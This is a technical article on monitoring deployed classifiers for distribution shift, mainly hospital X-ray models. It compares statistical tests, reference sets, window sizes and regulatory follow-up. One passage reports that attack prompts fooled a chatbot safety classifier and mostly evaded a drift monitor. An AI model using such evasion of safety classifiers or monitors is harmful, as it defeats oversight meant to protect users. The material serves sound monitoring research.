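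A nearly hidden shift can also go undetected in practice. If sensitivity falls to 0.65 instead of 0.633, the flag rate rises from 18% to 18.25%. The hard-label test can detect that change in principle, but it would need about 370,000 X-rays in each sample for 80% power. A clinic that takes 2,000 X-rays a week would need more than three years to collect one sample.

The test can also miss changes in features that the classifier ignores. Real image changes rarely lie entirely in the null space, and in the experiments of Badea and colleagues they affected the outputs much more than random changes would have. But most of the change still did not affect the outputs, and with 200 images the logit test missed about half of the alterations. Even if exact blind spots are rare, as has been speculated, that gives a hospital little reassurance about a window of ordinary size.

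The reply doesn't apply to concept shift, because Rabanser and colleagues were discussing changes in the inputs. Concept shift can result from an ordinary committee decision to adopt a new grading scale. The test cannot detect this shift because the images stay the same when the scale changes.

An adversary can deliberately search for exact blind spots. Hallberg Szabadváry picked handwritten letters whose highest softmax scores matched those of digits, and a monitor of that score could not distinguish the letters from digits. To do this to a real system, an attacker would need to know its scores or estimate them by trial and error. Such an attack is a realistic worry for a bank's fraud detector, but much less so for a hospital's X-ray classifier.

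## Does an alarm mean that the classifier has got worse?

An alarm does not necessarily mean that the classifier has got worse. It is evidence that the classifier's outputs have changed, which can happen without the classifier making more mistakes. In the earlier example of an outbreak that raises pneumonia from 10% to 15% of patients, a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 flags enough extra patients to cause an alarm, but it is still right 90% of the time. The share of flagged patients who have pneumonia rises from 50% to 61%.

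Badea and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift, which correspond to three questions:

| Question | Kind of shift | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Have the data changed? | Detectable | A test on inputs, embeddings or outputs |
| Has something that the classifier uses changed? | Task-relevant | A test on outputs |
| Has performance fallen? | Harmful | True labels |

A test on the outputs answers the first two questions, because a fixed classifier's outputs can change only if something it uses has changed. A test on embeddings answers only the first question. In the null-space experiment, it raised alarms even though no output had changed. Neither test answers the third question, and performance can also fall without an alarm, as might happen if the grading scale changed.

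### Alarms about harmless shifts

Rabanser and colleagues tested for shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. They used images from 0 to 175 degrees as the reference set and images from 180 to 355 degrees as the new data. Their tests detected a shift, and correctly detected none when the researchers mixed all the angles at random. But the classifier recognised the objects about as well from the new angles, so it was safe to keep using.

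The tests also unexpectedly detected a harmless shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which should look alike. Many of the most unusual images were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. Comparing the pixels of the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni cut-off of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is strong evidence that the sixes differ, but a p-value doesn't measure whether the difference makes a classifier less accurate.

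*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines a naturally occurring shift, the arrival of COVID-19 at a hospital system in Ontario. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the arrival, and a classifier for 14 findings. An MMD test on image features and the classifier's outputs detected the shift after a delay, but the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with a condition scores higher than a random patient without it.

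Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data. Their result also shows that a change in the data is a poor sign of lower performance. However, a stable average AUROC doesn't prove that the shift was harmless. AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, so it would stay the same if every score became too high but the ranking didn't change. An average over 14 findings can also hide a problem with one of them. When Kore and colleagues simulated a larger share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but those for some individual findings changed more.

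### Labelling the most unusual cases

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a detected shift is harmful. They train a domain classifier, pick the cases it most confidently identifies as new, and get true labels for those. If the deployed classifier often gets these cases wrong, they treat the shift as harmful. The check correctly classified the COIL-100 shift as harmless. It gave a warning when they rotated, moved and enlarged MNIST digits, which did lower accuracy. They report that the check needs labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases in the sample.

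Labelling the most unusual cases first takes fewer labels when the harm is concentrated in those cases. Suppose 5% of a clinic's X-rays come from a faulty scanner, and the classifier is right for 50% of those and 90% of the rest. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, and detecting that drop reliably would take labels for about 1,900 randomly chosen images. If the domain classifier ranks the faulty images first, labelling the top 20 should reveal about ten errors instead of the usual two.

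But the 50% accuracy on those 20 images is a poor estimate of accuracy on the whole window, which is 88%. The check can also miss errors on images that look ordinary, and it depends on a domain classifier, which learns poorly from small windows.

### Does a larger change mean more harm?

Even if an alarm doesn't prove harm, the size of the change might still predict it. Badea and colleagues tested this with the two chest X-ray classifiers and 30 image alterations (ten types at three strengths each) from their blind-spot experiments. The embedding test had detected 97% of these alterations and the logit test 52%.

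Their main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of disease and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the patient has the disease and 0.49 if not.

For each measure of change, they fitted a simple regression to predict how much the Brier score worsens. They fitted it on one classifier and nine types of alteration, then tested it on the other classifier with the tenth type. The baseline prediction was the average worsening in the data used for fitting. The table gives each measure's prediction error divided by the baseline's, so values below 1 are better than the baseline. The last two columns give the same ratio for predicting the worsening in AUROC and in the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.

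| Measure of change | Brier score | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Mean logit | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Mean embedding | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on embeddings | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The change in mean predicted probability best predicted a worse Brier score, with an average error of 0.0068 compared with 0.0148 for the constant guess. The two embedding measures did no better than the constant guess. For AUROC and F1, MMD on embeddings did best and the change in mean predicted probability did worst. MMD on probabilities was never the best of the five measures, but it beat the constant guess in every column.

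Simple arithmetic explains part of this reversal. Suppose an alteration raises every predicted probability p by the same amount d, and the average prediction used to match the frequency of the disease. With y as the outcome, the average squared error becomes

mean (p + d − y)² = mean (p − y)² + d².

The Brier score therefore worsens by d², but AUROC stays the same because the ranking of patients does not change. Badea and colleagues confirmed this by adding the same constant to every image's logit for each disease. The Brier score rose by up to 0.00135 and AUROC did not change.

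The good result for mean predicted probability may not hold in a real hospital. Badea and colleagues measured harm on the same X-rays before and after altering them, so the patients were equally ill and any rise in the predictions was an error. In an outbreak, the mean prediction should rise because more patients are ill.

The classifiers were also weak. The researchers had planned to require an average AUROC of at least 0.75, but the two classifiers reached only 0.733 and 0.714. The researchers kept both, disclosed the change of plan, and repeated the experiment with two other networks, which scored 0.765 and 0.772. Mean predicted probability was again the best predictor of a worse Brier score, with a ratio of 0.40. But this time the embedding measures also beat the constant guess, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59, so their failure in the main experiment may have been specific to the first two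 classifiers.

Some detectable changes did no harm. Calibration got worse in 38 of the 60 combinations of classifier and alteration in the main experiment, and better in the other 22.

### Why doesn't an alarm show the cause?

A new scanner can shift a classifier's outputs in the same way as an outbreak, but the right response to one can do harm if the cause is the other. If pneumonia has risen from 10% to 30% of patients, a standard correction uses Bayes' rule to update the scores, raising a 30% probability of pneumonia to 62%. But if the extra pneumonia flags come from a scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy, the scores are already too high, and the correction raises them further.

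Roschewitz and colleagues developed a procedure to identify the kind of shift without labels for the new cases:

1. Run Duo, their combined test on outputs and image features. Continue only if it raises an alarm.
2. Estimate the new class frequencies from the classifier's outputs, as if only those frequencies had changed.
3. Resample the reference set so that its class frequencies match the estimate.
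4. Compare the image features again. If the difference is no longer significant, report a prevalence shift.
5. If the features still differ, repeat the soft-score test with the resampled reference set. If the outputs differed before but no longer do, report both a prevalence shift and a covariate shift. Otherwise, report only a covariate shift.

The procedure works because a pure prevalence shift changes only the mix of sick and healthy patients. Giving the reference set the same mix should make the two samples alike again.

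With 500 images, it correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts on average, and with 1,000 images 95%. It identified 89% of changes of scanner or data source with 500 images (250 exams for mammograms). Mixed shifts were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of them, but only about three quarters in the Spanish chest X-rays.

The hardest case for this procedure is a scanner change that affects the classifier's outputs almost as an outbreak would. Step 2 would then estimate a false rise in disease, and step 3 would build a reference set whose outputs match the new ones. The features would still differ because of the scanner, so the procedure would report a mixed shift although no more patients were ill. The high accuracy for scanner changes doesn't rule out this error. The soft-score test missed most of those changes on mammograms, which suggests that many of them barely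 affected the outputs.

Small windows cause the opposite error. Step 4 treats a non-significant difference as evidence that the features match, but a test on a small sample may have too little power to detect a remaining difference.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't distinguish a change of patients from a change of scanner, and suggest adding records such as age and scanner model. Identifying the kind of shift doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen, either.

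### Can a test react only to harmful shifts?

Some researchers have tried to build tests that ignore harmless shifts. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposes one called Detectron. It trains new versions of the classifier to fit the original training data while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the new cases. The less the new cases resemble the training data, the more easily a version can do both.

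With N new cases, Detectron gives each disagreement a weight of 1/(N + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more training case right. It trains up to five versions, each on the cases where the earlier ones still agreed with the deployed classifier. It then measures the share of new cases on which at least one version disagreed, and raises an alarm if this share is above the 95th percentile of the shares from 100 runs on ordinary cases. A second form of Detectron uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare how uncertain the combined predictions are on new and ordinary cases.

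*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which avoids this retraining and needs no training data after deployment. Its classifier has a Bayesian last layer, which gives a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single set of scores. D3M draws many sets of predictions from this range, measures how often each set disagrees with the classifier's usual predictions, and keeps the highest rate. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with the rates from samples of held-out reference cases.

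The table compares the published detection rates of the soft-score test, the second form of Detectron and D3M. The shifts come from a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, tissue slides from different hospitals, and heart patients from different hospitals.

| Shift | New cases | Soft-score test | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 7% | 35% | 40% |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 12% | 92% | 74% |
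| Tissue slides | 10 | 16% | 97% | 89% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Heart patients | 10 | 13% | 45% | 38% |
| Heart patients | 50 | 46% | 100% | 69% |

Both methods did far better than the soft-score test on tiny windows. Their advantage shrinks as windows grow, and on the heart data the soft-score test matched Detectron by 100 cases. D3M's results varied a lot between runs. On the heart data, its average detection rate was lower with 20 cases (25%) than with 10.

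D3M had an unfair advantage in this comparison. Its developers allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, but their figures for the other tests are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5%.

All three shifts in the table lower the classifier's accuracy, so a test that raised an alarm at every change in the data could score just as well on them. The results therefore show that Detectron and D3M can detect harmful shifts, but not that they raise no alarm when a shift is harmless.

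The D3M paper includes a test on a harmless shift. A classifier was trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored on later half-year periods. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. Another classifier was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on mixtures that included other age groups. Its performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the shift, including the soft-score test. This is the most direct evidence that a test can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, but it comes from only one of each. D3M may just be less sensitive to small changes than the other methods, which would produce the same pattern if the age shift was large.

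Disagreement between classifiers also doesn't prove that the deployed one has got worse. If two classifiers fit the old data equally well and disagree about a new X-ray, at least one of them is wrong, but it may not be the deployed one. Their disagreement shows that the old data don't determine the right answer. D3M's theory links disagreement to worse performance by assuming that the relation between input and label has not changed and that the disagreement is large enough.

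D3M may have a further weakness. It draws its alternative labels at random according to the classifier's softened scores, so they differ from the usual prediction more often when the classifier is less confident. D3M therefore works much like a test for a fall in average confidence, which misses inputs on which a network is wrong but very confident, such as Sun and Lampert's bobcats.

Neither method works with a black-box classifier. Detectron needs the training data and the ability to train new versions of the classifier, and D3M needs a network with the special last layer. A hospital that buys a closed product can still run the soft-score test, but it can't run Detectron or D3M.

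### What do a few labels add?

True labels measure harm directly, and unlabelled cases can make a small number of them go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the labels of the unlabelled cases. They then use the true labels to correct for that model's mistakes:

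estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, judged by guessed labels + (true error on labelled cases − error on the same cases, judged by guessed labels).

Suppose the error rate estimated from the guessed labels is 8% on the unlabelled cases and 9% on the labelled cases, where the true rate is 14%. The estimate on the labelled cases is about 5 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled cases is 13%.

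The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, though it is more precise when that model guesses well. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the classifier's average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on its original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The limit on false alarms covers the whole monitoring period and requires no assumption about the second model. The labelled cases have to be a random sample, so a hospital couldn't label only the patients that the classifier flags.

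Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method, which uses guessed labels for the unlabelled images, raised an alarm at about step 760. A method that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800, and a method that used no labels raised none during the experiment. They also monitored a language model that answered questions. Its error passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with guessed labels and about step 530 without them.

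Most of the benefit therefore came from the true labels, and the guesses made the alarm only slightly earlier. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms.

Averaging the error since deployment can delay alarms much further. If a classifier has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 steps and then 20%, its average error takes another 1,000 steps to reach 15%. To find out whether the classifier has got worse this month, a hospital would need to label a random sample of this month's cases and measure the error on those alone.

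## What does it take to run the test on a deployed classifier?

The calculations take a few lines of code. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which cases to compare, how many to collect before testing, and when to raise an alarm.

### Choosing the reference set

The classifier must not have been trained on the reference cases. Alibi Detect's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov data drift detector on CIFAR-10* shows why, using a network that classifies 93% of the test photographs correctly. When the soft-score test compared two random halves of the 10,000 test images, the smallest of its ten p-values was 0.12, far above the cut-off of 0.005. When it compared the 50,000 training images with the test images, it detected a shift. A test on an untrained autoencoder's features detected none, so the two sets of photographs were probably much alike, and the network was probably more confident about the images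 it was trained on.

The same rule applies to anything else a tester fits to data. Seldon's *Drift Detection* warns that fitting a step such as PCA on the reference set can make the test oversensitive, because PCA then suits the reference cases better than new ones.

Held-out cases can still be unrepresentative. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift even between MNIST's official training and test sets. A hospital's validation data may be much less random. For example, the developers may have included extra pneumonia patients to measure sensitivity precisely. If 30% of the validation patients have pneumonia and 10% of the clinic's patients do, the test will probably raise an alarm on the first window, even though nothing at the clinic has changed.

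That first alarm is useful because some of the validated figures may not apply at this clinic. But the same alarm would then return every week and hide any new change. Once radiologists have checked the classifier's accuracy on a sample of local cases, the clinic can build a second reference set from its own first months of data. Ideally, that set should cover a full year, because otherwise the test may raise an alarm every winter.

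The tester should then freeze the reference set. Alibi Detect can instead update it after each test, but this can make the test miss a shift that is still present. In its CIFAR-10 example, the test raised an alarm when it compared 25,000 training images with the reference set, and the software then added some of those images to the set. By the next test, about 71% of the reference images came from the training data, so a new sample of training images raised no alarm, even though it still differed from the original reference set.

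The test is most likely to miss slow changes in this way. Suppose pneumonia rises by one percentage point a week, from 10% to 20% of patients, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. If the clinic compares 1,000 X-rays each week with 1,000 from the week before, the hard-label test has a power of about 7%. If it compares them with 1,000 X-rays from before the rise, the power reaches about 99% by the tenth week.

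In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Jun Wen Leong recommends a rolling reference set for long deployments in which harmless traffic gradually changes. This would reduce nuisance alarms, but the software can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. It seems safer for a person to replace the reference set after checking some labels, and to keep the old set for comparison.

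A new version of the classifier needs new reference scores. If the hospital has kept the reference images, it can run the new version on them, unless the developers used those images to train it. In that case, the hospital needs new images.

### How large should the window be?

A larger window can reveal smaller changes, but it takes longer to fill. Suppose a clinic takes 2,000 X-rays a week, has 10,000 reference X-rays and tests only the pneumonia score, at α = 0.05:

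| X-rays in the window | Time to fill it | Smallest gap that raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Less than a day | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | Half a week | 0.045 |
| 2,000 | One week | 0.033 |
| 8,000 | Four weeks | 0.020 |

If an outbreak causes a true gap of 0.05, the test will usually miss it with 200 X-rays and usually detect it with 2,000. The clinic could also run a daily test for sudden failures and a monthly one for small changes, and divide α between them.

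A small window of recent scores is enough to detect a change that is sudden and affects every input. Leong studied four classifiers that screen chatbot prompts for harmful content. Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, most of them harmful. After every prompt, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor compared the latest scores with a fixed sample from the start of the stream. On average, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change with a window of 100 scores, and about 46 prompts after it with a window of 200. But in a simulation where only some of the later prompts changed, the window of 100 detected the shift 80% of the time only when at least 20% of those prompts changed.

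The size of the reference set also mattered. In another of Leong's experiments, the share of shifted prompts rose gradually to 30%. The monitor detected the change in four of ten streams with 100 reference scores and in all ten with 500. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the larger set, because the harmless part of each stream consisted of those same 500 scores.

With very large windows, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. With a million cases in each sample, a gap of 0.002 is significant, though a change in 0.2% of cases may not matter. Testers should report the gap along with the p-value, and decide beforehand how large a gap is worth investigating. The gaps between past, uneventful weeks and the reference set are a good guide. Alibi Detect can return the gap for each class, according to Seldon.

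Windows should also cover comparable periods. Pullu and colleagues divided a stream of shopping data into 50 consecutive blocks and added artificial changes to some of them. All their tests also reacted strongly to one unaltered block, which the researchers attribute to daily traffic patterns. A hospital that sees mostly emergencies on Sundays should compare Sundays with earlier Sundays, or use windows of whole weeks.

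### Several images of one patient

Repeated images of one patient can raise the false-alarm rate, as the four images per exam probably did in the mammography data of Roschewitz and colleagues. If the four scores from each exam were identical, 4,000 images would contain only as much information as 1,000. A single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at α = 0.05 would then raise a false alarm about 75% of the time, and a hard-label test with two classes about 33% of the time. Real images of one patient are less alike, so the increase is usually smaller.

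The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov formula counts each exam as four independent cases, even when whole exams are sampled, as Roschewitz and colleagues did. A hospital can avoid this by choosing one image per patient at random or averaging each patient's scores, as long as it does the same in both samples. Without either step, an intensive-care patient who has an X-ray every morning would count seven times in a weekly window.

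### Fitting the threshold to the data

Instead of relying on the standard cut-off, a tester can measure which p-values occur when nothing has changed. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt do this with random splits of the reference data. Adapted to a hospital, the procedure is:

1. Collect enough reference cases to fill both samples, such as 12,000 X-rays for a reference set of 10,000 and a window of 2,000.
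2. Divide them at random into groups of those sizes, and keep each patient's images together.
3. Run the test and record the smallest of its p-values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 results.
5. Use the fifth-smallest result as the new cut-off for the smallest p-value. It replaces α/K.

The fitted cut-off automatically accounts for tied scores, overlapping tests and the coarse p-values of small samples. It also accounts for repeated images of the same patient if the splits keep each patient's images together. Fitting it takes 100 extra runs, which the hospital needs to do only once for each classifier, reference set and window size.

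However, 100 splits don't determine the cut-off very precisely. If the results behave like independent draws, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. With 1,000 splits and the 50th-smallest result, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. The test runs so quickly on stored scores that there is rarely a reason to stop at 100.

Very rare classes can make the procedure fail, because the p-values without a shift may be bunched close to 1, as they were in three of the datasets that Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt used. If 97 of the 100 splits give a p-value of exactly 1, the cut-off, which is the fifth-smallest p-value, is also 1, and a rule that raises an alarm at or below the cut-off would always raise one. The tester should look at the list of p-values before using it, and consider the hard-label test with an exact p-value for the rare class.

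Random splits also can't reproduce the ordinary variation from week to week. Leong set a threshold using one kind of harmless prompt and then monitored a mixture that included conversations, computer code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. After Leong recalibrated the threshold on the mixture, the rate fell to 2.6%. The experiment used only one of the four classifiers, but ordinary variation probably causes false alarms in hospitals too. If the clinic has records from past weeks when nothing went wrong, it should run the test on those weeks and see how often it raises an alarm.

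### Testing every week

If weekly tests with a false-alarm rate of 5% were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

But the tests aren't independent, because they all use the same reference set. If that set has unusually few flagged X-rays, the share flagged will look slightly high in every later week. For a hard-label test with two classes and samples of equal size, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 63%. The average is 2.6 false alarms a year with or without independence, so years that have any average about four. A clinic therefore can't assume that alarms in two successive weeks confirm each other. Repeating the test with a different sample of reference cases is a better check, and a larger reference set reduces the problem.

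The simplest way to limit false alarms over a year is to divide α by 52. Each test then uses a cut-off of about 0.001, and the clinic needs about 2.1 times as many cases to keep the same critical gap.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks and can limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (2020), which monitors a single model output over time, argues that many older change-detection methods have flawed statistical guarantees.

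Leong's sliding window has no such guarantee either, so Leong calibrated it by simulation. For each classifier, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest gap in each, and used the 97th percentile of those gaps as the threshold. This should give a false alarm in about 3% of streams, but the measured rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Fifty streams may be too few to estimate such a high percentile well.

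These false alarms were the monitor's main weakness. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams, but Leong counted only 694 (87%) as valid detections, because in the other 106 the monitor had raised an alarm before the shift or in a matching stream with no shift. The streams also switched abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, which made the shifts easier to detect. In a separate experiment with 22 attack prompts that had fooled one of the classifiers, the monitor on that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the attacks had led the classifier to give most of the harmful prompts the same low scores as harmless ones.

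### An alarm at every position

The choice of inputs can make a test useless. Pullu and colleagues ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 11 columns of a 137.5-million-row table of shopping data that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. One column was an artificial label that they altered in some blocks. The tests raised an alarm in every block, altered or not.

Two of the columns contained identifiers, with about 5.9 million and 183,000 different values. The researchers compared the first 10,000 rows of a reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each block, and the identifiers always produced a gap of about 0.20. With 11 columns and samples of those sizes, the critical gap is only about 0.021. The altered label produced a gap of about 0.06, which the test on that column could have detected, but the identifiers had already caused the test to report a shift.

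Pullu and colleagues didn't separate two possible causes. Identifiers may change constantly as sellers add new products, or the first rows of each block may not be typical of the rest. The researchers suggest removing the identifier columns or sampling both tables in the same way.

This failure involved table columns, not softmax scores. A classifier's scores don't include identifiers, so the soft-score test avoids the first cause unless the classifier itself relies on them, but the second cause still applies. For example, if a hospital tests the first 500 X-rays of each week against a random sample from last year, the test may only detect how Mondays differ from the week as a whole.

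### What the software does by default

According to Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks*, Alibi Detect's Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by default uses a significance level of 0.05, applies the Bonferroni correction, and leaves the reference set unchanged. DataEval, another library, has the same defaults. These defaults are sensible, but users can still make several kinds of mistakes.

The library tests whatever numbers it receives, so passing in the images alone is a mistake. The user has to supply the softmax scores or a function that computes them. With a two-class classifier, one of the two scores is enough.

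The library can also give a separate result for each class instead of one for the whole batch. Seldon notes that the library does not correct for multiple tests in this mode, so a user who treats any positive result as an alarm will get too many false alarms.

A third mistake is to compare true labels with predicted ones, because the test needs predictions in both samples. To monitor changes in class frequencies, Seldon suggests setting up a detector with the labels from the reference set and then giving it the model's predicted labels. If those reference labels are the true ones, the classifier's ordinary errors will look like a shift. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 flags 18% of patients when 10% have pneumonia. With 1,000 cases in each sample, X² is about 27, above the limit of 3.84, even if nothing has changed.

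Companies should also check the licence, since Seldon's *Overview* calls the library "source-available", and source-available software isn't necessarily free for commercial use.

### What should happen after an alarm?

An alarm may be harmless, so the clinic should start with the easiest checks. It should find out whether someone updated the software, changed an image setting or altered how the system selects cases. It should also check which scores changed and whether the change comes from one scanner or department. If these checks don't explain the alarm, or if the explanation could affect accuracy, radiologists should label a random sample of recent cases.

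For a commercial medical product, much of this work falls to the manufacturer. Koch and colleagues explain how shift tests could fit into the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, using a retinopathy-screening product as their example:

- Article 83 requires the manufacturer to run a post-market surveillance system, which monitors the product's safety and performance throughout its life. The manufacturer must use the results to update its analysis of benefits and risks, and take corrective action where necessary.
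- Article 84 covers the surveillance plan. In their proposal, an alarm starts the procedures in this plan.
- Articles 85 and 86 cover reports. The manufacturer would document every detected shift, the investigation and any action it took.

In this scheme, the manufacturer regularly compares data from hospitals with data from its clinical validation. After an alarm, it looks for a cause, such as a change in patients or equipment. It then asks whether hospitals are still using the product as intended and whether its performance could have fallen. Koch and colleagues stress that not every shift needs correction. If one does, the manufacturer makes the correction and informs the authorities and the notified body, the organisation that assesses the product.

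Koch and colleagues propose shift testing as a way to meet the general duty of surveillance in the provisions they cite, but they don't claim that the law requires a shift test. For the United States, they mention the Food and Drug Administration's principles for good machine-learning practice and its predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes changes to its software before making them. They see these as signs of growing interest in monitoring, but don't describe a corresponding US procedure. Their account dates from 2024, so manufacturers should work from the current legal texts.

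Koch and colleagues expect manufacturers to run the tests, because an outside auditor may lack technical knowledge of the product. The soft-score test requires less of this knowledge, so a hospital could run it alone. The hospital could also send the manufacturer scores instead of images, so that less patient data would leave the hospital.

Koch and colleagues recommend trying shift tests on records of shifts that a deployed product has encountered, before using the tests in a live surveillance system. Such a trial would also show how many alarms staff would have had to investigate.
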